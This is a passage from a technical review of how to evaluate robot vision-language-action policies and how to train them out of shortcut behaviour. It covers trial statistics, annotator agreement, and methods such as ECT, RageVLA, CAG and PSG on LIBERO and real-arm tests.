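The success condition can also introduce errors. In a simulated task where one arm passes a cube to the other, the benchmark counts success as soon as the second gripper touches the raised cube, before the handover is complete. Wang added a stricter check that allowed two seconds for a secure hold. It rejected 183 of one policy's successes, but in 120 of these the gripper still held the cube ten seconds later. Videos of a sample of the trials help to catch both false successes and false failures.

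For each trial in the cup task, the engineer should record the starting positions, which cup the arm approached first, where that cup stood, and whether the arm lifted it. An annotator then labels what the rollout shows, such as the requested task, the original task, another demonstrated task or no coherent movement, much as Chen and colleagues did. The annotator should not know which policy produced the video or what the engineer predicted.

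A second annotator should label at least some of the videos independently. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each annotator assigned labels at random while keeping their own label proportions. Suppose two annotators agree on 36 of 40 rollouts, and each labels 30 as a familiar motion and 10 as the requested motion. Then $p_e=0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$ and $\kappa=0.73$. If each instead labels 38 as familiar and they still agree on 36, $p_e$ is 0.905 and $\kappa$ is about −0.05. Raw agreement is 90 per cent in both cases, but in the second the annotators never both label the same rollout as the requested motion.

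The distance from a rollout to the nearest demonstration can support the labels, but this distance needs a baseline, as does the similarity score for diffusion policies. Wang compared a diffusion policy's action chunks with the expert's movements in held-out demonstrations. In 94 per cent of 160 cases, the policy's chunk was closer to a stored training chunk than the expert's was. This is consistent with the policy recalling stored movements, but Wang notes that a policy that only smooths its training data could give the same result.

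### How many trials

Suppose the policy picks up the right cup in 18 of 20 trials with nuisance changes and in 4 of 20 with the cups swapped. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The Wilson intervals are about 70 to 97 per cent for the nuisance changes and 8 to 42 per cent for the swap. The observed difference is 70 points, and Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of 40 to 84 points for it. Wilson intervals also work near zero. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the Wilson interval is 0 to 16 per cent, whereas the simpler normal approximation gives an interval of zero width.

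Twenty trials per test are therefore enough to detect a large gap, but the interval doesn't show why the 16 failures happened. If the arm also approached the red cup first in only 4 of the 20 swap trials, it probably wasn't choosing at random. A policy that picked a cup at random would approach the red one first 4 times or fewer in about 0.6 per cent of 20-trial experiments.

Detecting small differences takes far more data. An engineer needs nearly 400 independent trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent. Jiang and colleagues calculated that the reported scores were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8 per cent of claimed improvements over the best LIBERO results.

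Trials also have to be independent for these calculations to hold. Twenty trials with the cups in almost the same place provide less information than twenty different layouts. Gao and colleagues note that shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation can make robot trials correlated, and recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites.

### Pair the starting states

Comparing two policies from the same starting states removes some of the noise. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which an evaluator ran each policy twice from each of ten starting states. The evaluator used an image overlay to put the objects back in place, did not know which policy was running, and had not helped collect data or train the policies.

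In its real-robot comparisons, *Mulligan* (2026) uses a shared set of 50 starting states, labels the policies anonymously, and alternates between them within a session. It cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 from identical starting states after an unrelated change to the laboratory. A change like that could also distort the comparison between nuisance and swap trials, so the engineer should mix the two instead of running them on different days.

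*Mulligan* analyses its paired results with an exact McNemar test, which counts only the starting states where one policy succeeds and the other fails. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 4 of 20 swap trials and a retrained one in 10. If the new policy succeeds wherever the old one did, those states split 6 to 0 in its favour and the two-sided p-value is 0.03. If the old policy succeeds in 2 states where the new one fails, the split is 8 to 2 and the p-value is 0.11. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the split to tell them apart.

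### Stop early only with a suitable test

With ordinary tests, checking the result after every few trials and stopping once it looks significant produces too many false positives. For example, checking at the 5 per cent level after each of five large, equal batches raises the false-positive rate to about 14 per cent.

Sequential tests let evaluators check results repeatedly while controlling the error rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one for success-or-failure results that needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Gao and colleagues describe using it with 10 to 50 trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures that are more informative than success or failure.

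### Reading the results

The table lists patterns that could appear in the cup task, each with the explanations it supports and a test that would help distinguish them.

| Result | Possible explanations | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Right cup in every test, including at the front of the table | The policy finds the named cup, or the demonstrations covered more layouts than the engineer realised | Hold out a whole region of the table in training and test there |
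| Old place after the swap, right cup after the new request | The instruction selects a familiar place | Swap the cups and ask for the blue one; this rule sends the arm right, to the red cup |
| Old place after both the swap and the new request | The scene selects a place, or the new instruction never reached the model | Check the text input, then change the mat, lighting and camera angle one at a time |
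| Red cup after both the swap and the new request | The scene selects an object, or the new instruction never reached the model | Check the text input, then change only the mat |
| Follows a 10-centimetre shift but fails the swap | Vision corrects a reach towards a familiar place | Move the cup by increasing distances and leave its old place empty |
| Each cup about half the time | The policy ignores colour, or competing cues have similar influence | Repeat each starting state with different noise and see whether the choice changes |
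| Approaches the right cup but doesn't lift it | Poor grasping, or an unreachable position | Try a scripted grasp, then run the policy with only that cup on the table |
| Stops early or never moves | Conflicting cues, repetition of the previous action, or an unfamiliar scene | Restore the original instruction; if the policy receives past frames, run the copycat test |
| Fails after nuisance changes too | Weak perception, accumulated errors, or a fragile skill | Return to the original conditions and reintroduce the changes one at a time |

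## Training changes that make policies act on the task

If a policy returns to the red cup's old place after a swap, an engineer can change its demonstrations, its loss, its architecture or the way it computes actions at run time. Remedies for repeating the previous action don't help a policy that receives only current images, and JEDI's penalties require a demonstration in the input. When the policy receives only an instruction and current images, the training loss has to penalise it for using one without the other.

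### Same instruction, different action

In Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), Chen and colleagues train on pairs of demonstrations, $(s,\ell,a)$ and $(s',\ell,a')$, that share an instruction but require different actions. The images must show which action is correct. Xing and colleagues instead edit images to change the view or background while keeping the recorded action.

In LIBERO, a program builds the second demonstration from the first:

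1. It mirrors the scene left to right, front to back or both, and in some tasks also shifts objects.
2. It transforms the gripper's recorded path to match.
3. A controller follows the new path in the simulator and records the movement that the arm achieves.
4. The program keeps the recording only if the robot completes the task.

The replay is necessary because the robot's base stays in place, so the arm has to reach the mirrored positions through different joint angles.

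The ECT loss adds the ordinary imitation losses $L_\theta$ of the two demonstrations:

$$\mathcal L_{ECT}=\mathbb E\big[L_\theta(s,\ell,a)+L_\theta(s',\ell,a')\big]$$

Both demonstrations enter the same update, with the same flow-matching noise and the same value of $\tau$. If every demonstration appears equally often, the average is twice the ordinary loss on the enlarged dataset, so pairing changes the individual updates but not which policies fit the data best.

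CAST, a method by Catherine Glossop and colleagues, keeps the observation fixed and changes the instruction and the action. The two cups show how the approaches complement each other:

| Instruction | Red cup left, blue cup right | Blue cup left, red cup right |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red cup" | Left | Right |
| "Pick up the blue cup" | Right | Left |

ECT supplies pairs along a row, where the instruction alone no longer predicts the direction but the scene still does. CAST supplies pairs down a column, where the instruction alone is enough. When all four cases are equally common, each cue by itself carries no information about the direction, and the two together determine it:

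$$I(a;\ell)=I(a;s)=0, \qquad I(a;\ell,s)=1\ \text{bit}$$

### What the data and the loss contribute

To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5 using the same number of steps and examples per update, and repeated each run three times. They kept the language model's weights fixed. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions.

| Suite | Original demonstrations | With ECT data | With ECT data and loss |
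|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Object | 38.3 | 71.1 | 70.8 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 |
| Long | 12.7 | 29.5 | 34.7 |
| Average | 36 | 56 | 59 |

The new data account for about 20 of the 23 points. The paired loss adds 2 to 5 points on three suites and nothing on Object. Paired sampling also changed the balance between original and altered scenes, which may explain this small gain instead of the loss.

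The added scenes did not duplicate the test scenes. In the closest pair of added and swapped test layouts for the same task, objects and fixtures differed in position by an average of 6.4 centimetres. Success in the original scenes stayed at about 96 per cent.

The added data raised average success on new tasks from 21 to 30 per cent, and adding the paired loss as well gave 28 per cent. On Goal, the data raised success from 21 to 41 per cent. Goal combines one scene with ten instructions, so mirroring it fills both rows and both columns of the cup table. Object gained 14 points and Spatial gained none. Object's added scenes never come with a request for a different object, so some of the benefit extends beyond the distinctions in the added data.

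That transfer was limited on Spatial. When the instruction named a new destination, the released π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the ECT policy did so in only 3. When the instruction named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Chen and colleagues note that the combined training set shows the same destination words at different places, because it includes the Goal suite, but the object's name never varies in Spatial. To learn to use the object's name there, the policy would need demonstrations in which different names go with different grasps.

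Across the 381 targeted tests, the share of rollouts that followed the change rose from 27 to 48 per cent, while 47 per cent still followed a familiar behaviour. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for ECT, because training also updated different sets of weights in the two policies.

### Scenes that look too alike

Changing the required action during training helps only if the policy can see which action applies. On the Object suite, adding front-to-back mirrored copies to the training data lowered success in the original scenes from 94 to 24 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the camera view, in which the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image even though the robot had to reach elsewhere. Success stayed at 93 per cent with left-to-right mirroring and reached 97 per cent with front-to-back mirroring plus a shift.

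A policy that chose one of the two motions at random and completed it would still succeed about half the time in the original scenes. The fall to 24 per cent suggests that the policy also blended the motions or switched between them.

Training on scenes that look different is not sufficient either. In these single-suite runs, policies trained on the three mirrored datasets that preserved ordinary success reached at most 8 per cent success on swapped positions. Chen and colleagues used the same three constructions for Object in the four-suite training, where success on swaps reached 71 per cent. The runs also updated different weights, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from training on all four suites.

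### CALVIN and a real arm

Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. The positions of the drawer, slider, switch and button differ between CALVIN's three training scenes, so the same instruction requires different movements. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 in a fourth scene and counted how often it completed five instructions in a row.

| Training | All five completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 57.6 |
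| Original demonstrations, paired loss | 75.6 |
| With constructed demonstrations | 65.7 |
| With constructed demonstrations, paired loss | 70.6 |

Pairing existing demonstrations gained 18 points, far more than it did in LIBERO. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The versions with constructed data also covered only about a quarter of their larger dataset in the available training time, compared with one and a half passes through the original dataset.

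The strongest evidence that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number comes from experiments with a UR5e robot arm. Every main model learned from 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects into a box. The standard model had 100 demonstrations per object in one layout, while the ECT models had 25 per object in each of four layouts. People set up these layouts and demonstrated the task in them by hand.

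| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| New positions, unfamiliar white can | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the swap test, the researchers retrained the ECT models without the layout that matched the test. At new positions, the gain from varied layouts is much too large to be due to chance, but the further difference between 30 and 35 successes could be due to chance. Varying the layouts required arranging more scenes but no additional demonstrations.

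### Generated demonstrations and perceived positions

Simulators can produce far more layouts than people can set up. MimicGen, by Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues, splits human demonstrations into segments that each act on one object, then moves each segment with its object. Singh and Kanjilal use the same principle in RageVLA. If $O$ and $O'$ are the object's old and new poses, and $G_t$ is the gripper's recorded pose, then the new gripper pose is

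$$G'_t=O'O^{-1}G_t$$

The term $O^{-1}G_t$ gives the gripper's pose relative to the object. If a bowl moves 20 centimetres and turns by 90 degrees, the gripper's approach moves and turns with it. The simulator replays the transformed trajectory and discards it if it fails.

RoCoDA, by Ezra Ameperosa and colleagues, combines geometric and visual changes and resamples parts of the scene. Each policy in its evaluation handled a single task, so the evaluation did not address how a policy should choose a motion based on the instruction. ECT uses similar geometric changes but keeps only those that make the same instruction require a different action. Moving every object by a centimetre, for example, would add demonstrations without changing which action is required.

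For RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal usually placed every object and fixture at random. For instructions such as "the bowl next to the plate", they moved things only slightly, because larger movements could make the description false. They also moved tasks to other rooms and table surfaces, and added 20 paraphrases of each instruction. They generated 132,610 training trajectories from LIBERO's 6,500 human demonstrations.

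RageVLA also changes the policy's input. A detector lists each object's class, position, orientation and confidence, and a second network encodes the wrist camera's image. The action network receives both outputs, together with compact encodings of the main image and the instruction. The detector finds more than 99 per cent of objects, with a median position error below 3 millimetres.

Singh and Kanjilal tested whether the policy acts on the listed positions by altering its inputs at run time while leaving the camera images correct. The table shows success rates in per cent on the Object suite, each measured over 200 episodes.

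| Change to the inputs | Original layouts | Swapped layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Remove the object list | 96.5 | 69 |
| Remove the wrist code | 94 | 78 |
| Shuffle positions among the listed objects | 21.5 | 3 |

A policy that replayed recordings would still have succeeded in the original layouts after the shuffle. RageVLA usually followed the false positions instead, which is strong evidence that the positions it receives guide the arm. A wrong detection can therefore send the arm to the wrong place even when the image is clear.

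Without the object list, RageVLA still completed 69 per cent of the swapped tasks, compared with about 20 per cent for π0.5 in the same test. The varied training data therefore probably contribute much of the gain, although Singh and Kanjilal did not train versions that separate the effect of the data from that of the new inputs. Accurate positions are also not enough for a policy to identify which object or goal the instruction means. On the Goal suite, RageVLA does no better than π0.5 on swaps or new tasks.

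Enlarging the action network from 35 to 100 million parameters raised RageVLA's overall LIBERO-PRO score by only one point. The system's detector learned from the simulator's exact object positions and recognises only LIBERO's object classes, so moving the system to a real robot would require another source of labels.

### Separating actions from instructions

BayesVLA, by Xu and colleagues, divides the policy into two factors:

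$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\;\propto\;\pi_p(a\mid v)\,L(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The prior $\pi_p$ weights actions by how plausible they are given the images $v$, and the likelihood $L$ measures how well each action fits the instruction $\ell$. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to reaching for the left or right cup, and the likelihood for "blue cup" is 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. The policy then reaches right with probability 0.9. If training always paired this scene with the left cup, the prior might give left a weight of 0.99, and the policy would reach left with probability 0.92, even with the same likelihood.

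In Xu and colleagues' method, a pretrained grasping model proposes several grasps before the gripper touches an object, and a small network selects the one that fits the instruction. After contact, a diffusion model generates the movement. They first train the diffusion model without language, then freeze most of it and train additional layers that receive the instruction. They generally use separate halves of the data for the two stages, so that the new layers can't simply rely on what the first stage already fitted.

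This structure doesn't add alternative tasks that the training data lacks for a scene. If the scene always identifies the task, the first stage can fit the data from the scene alone, and the second gains nothing from the instruction. On the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO, BayesVLA completed 21 per cent of swapped tasks and 10 per cent of new ones. Xu and colleagues compare these results with 17 and 1 per cent for π0.5, but π0.5 reaches 11 per cent on new tasks when it receives the correct instruction. The apparent gain on new tasks may therefore come from the benchmark's loader fault.

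On Xu and colleagues' own pick-and-place benchmark, which has 10,000 demonstrations and 75 instructions, BayesVLA succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 56 per cent with unfamiliar ones, compared with 48 and 38 per cent for π0.5. Much of this lead depends on BayesVLA's pretrained grasping model. When the team used the diffusion model for the whole task instead, success fell slightly below π0.5's. The division into prior and likelihood also helps, since removing it lowered success substantially further.

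Tsagkas and colleagues separate finding the object from choosing the skill. Their policy, w²VLA, compares the object's name with patches of the image to map its likely location, and receives the skill's name as a separate input. Training removes the ordinary visual features half the time, so the policy can't always use an object's appearance to choose the movement. They report that w²VLA reliably transferred skills to other objects in tests where π0.5 and OTTER failed. The method requires each instruction to be split into a skill and an object first.

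### Guidance at run time

Guidance leaves the policy's weights unchanged and alters its predictions. Fang and colleagues introduced Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which predicts one action chunk with the instruction, $a_c$, and one without it, $a_u$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{CAG}=a_u+\omega(a_c-a_u)$$

Suppose a policy would move 20 centimetres left without an instruction and 4 centimetres left when asked for the blue cup on the right. With $\omega=1.5$, the combined prediction is 4 centimetres to the right.

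The prediction without an instruction can come from the same model or from a separate one trained only on images. The table shows results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF as percentages.

| Guidance | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Same model without the instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Separate images-only model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

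With the separate model, the policy performed the scene's old task much less often, but success on the requested task rose by only about a third as much. Guidance can redirect a policy only toward skills it already has, and Fang and colleagues found that too large an $\omega$ makes the movements less accurate.

They also compared guidance with additional demonstrations on a real arm. Each row of the table combines four alternative tasks with ten trials each.

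| Demonstrations per alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance alone, and combining them worked best.

Zhan and colleagues apply the same formula to action scores instead of finished actions. Their Residual Affordance Steering computes

$$\tilde s=s(a\mid o,\varnothing)+\gamma\big(s(a\mid o,\ell)-s(a\mid o,\varnothing)\big)$$

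where $\varnothing$ is an empty instruction and $\gamma>1$. Averaged over nine versions of the instruction, steering raised π0.5's success from 75.9 to 84.4 per cent. Adding paraphrases in training brought it to 87.0.

More than half of the gain from steering came from blank and generic instructions. But with a blank instruction, the difference between the two scores is zero, so the formula can't change the action. The improvement from 50 to 70.5 per cent with blank instructions must have another cause, such as a difference in training. On new combinations of familiar objects, steering alone lowered average success slightly, from 49.7 to 48.0 per cent.

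### When strengthening the instruction backfires

This kind of guidance works only if the instruction steers the policy towards the right object. In the instruction-led shortcut, the instruction steers it towards the object's old position. Suppose the red cup has moved to the right, but the policy's sideways velocity is −6 without an instruction and −10 when asked for the red cup, where negative values mean left. CAG with $\omega=1.5$ changes the velocity to −12, so the arm moves left even faster.

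This happened in tests by Zhang and colleagues, where π0.5 with CAG reached for the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21 without it. In most of the other attempts, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the instruction's two routes to the arm separately. It measures each route's effect on the flow velocity $v$ by blocking that route. Let $u_g$ be the velocity when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names, and $u_d$ the velocity when the action tokens can't read the instruction directly. The two effects are

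$$v_g=v-u_g, \qquad v_d=v-u_d$$

and the policy uses

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d$$

In the cup example, suppose the velocity is −14 with the image route blocked and −2 with the direct route blocked. Then $v_g=+4$ and $v_d=-8$. CAG amplified their sum, the overall effect of −4. PSG instead gives a velocity of $-10+20+8=+18$, which is towards the cup.

On the Object suite with swapped positions, PSG raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. With PSG, the policy reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none. In the original LIBERO scenes, PSG lowered success slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent, while CAG lowered it to 87.7 per cent.

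PSG depends on the policy having located the object. Neither part of the correction helped with the barbecue sauce, which π0.5's attention did not reliably identify by name. For targets more than 30 centimetres from their usual place, PSG reached 50 per cent. Replacing $v_g$ with a push in the target's true direction raised this to 81 per cent, so the policy's own signal was often too weak or inaccurate.

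### Costs and evidence

The next table compares success on swapped positions, averaged over Object, Goal and Spatial. Zhan and colleagues' method includes both steering and paraphrase training, and Zhang and colleagues measured its result. The baselines differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Baseline | Success before, % | Success after, % | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
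| ECT, data and loss | π0.5 with matched training | 44 | 67 | Altered scenes and retraining |
| RageVLA | Released π0.5 | 33 | 61 | Generated data, detector labels and a new policy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Released π0.5 | 32 | 46 | Retraining and an additional prediction |
| PSG | Same π0.5 weights | 32 | 45 | Three action-expert evaluations per step instead of one |
| CAG, same model | Same π0.5 weights | 32 | 30 | An additional prediction |

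ECT has the best-controlled evidence, with matched training and three runs of each version, and adds no computation when the robot acts, but its effect depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues trained GR00T-N1.7 on the ECT data from all four suites, it completed only 7 per cent of swapped Object tasks, up from none. GR00T's vision encoder stayed frozen, while π0.5's did not, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the difference.

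Zhan and colleagues' method did well on swaps even though its formula strengthens the whole instruction. Its retraining may explain this, since the comparison does not separate the effects of training and steering. PSG needs no retraining, but Zhang and colleagues chose its settings on 11 tasks using starting states that also appear in the final tests.

On a real robot, CAG increased the time per action chunk from 80 to 127 milliseconds. The version with a separate images-only model took 133 milliseconds and increased memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes.

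### Reinforcement learning after cloning

Reinforcement learning in familiar scenes does not discourage shortcuts, since both cup policies earn the reward there. Chen and colleagues also tested whether this training preserves ECT's gains. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train three π0.5 policies for 40 more rounds on LIBERO's original instructions and scenes. Success during training rose from about 80 to 88 per cent for each. The table gives average success over all four suites, in per cent, for the ordinary policy and the one trained with both parts of ECT.

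| Policy | Swaps, before | Swaps, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 34 | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| ECT data and loss | 57 | 55 | 28 | 28 |

The ECT policy kept most of its advantage, although its success rate on swapped Long tasks fell from 32 to 24 per cent. Each result comes from a single reinforcement-learning run, and longer training might change the outcome.

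Rewards could distinguish between the two cup policies if practice included scenes with the cups swapped, because the policy that always goes left would fail in them. Chen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with such scenes.
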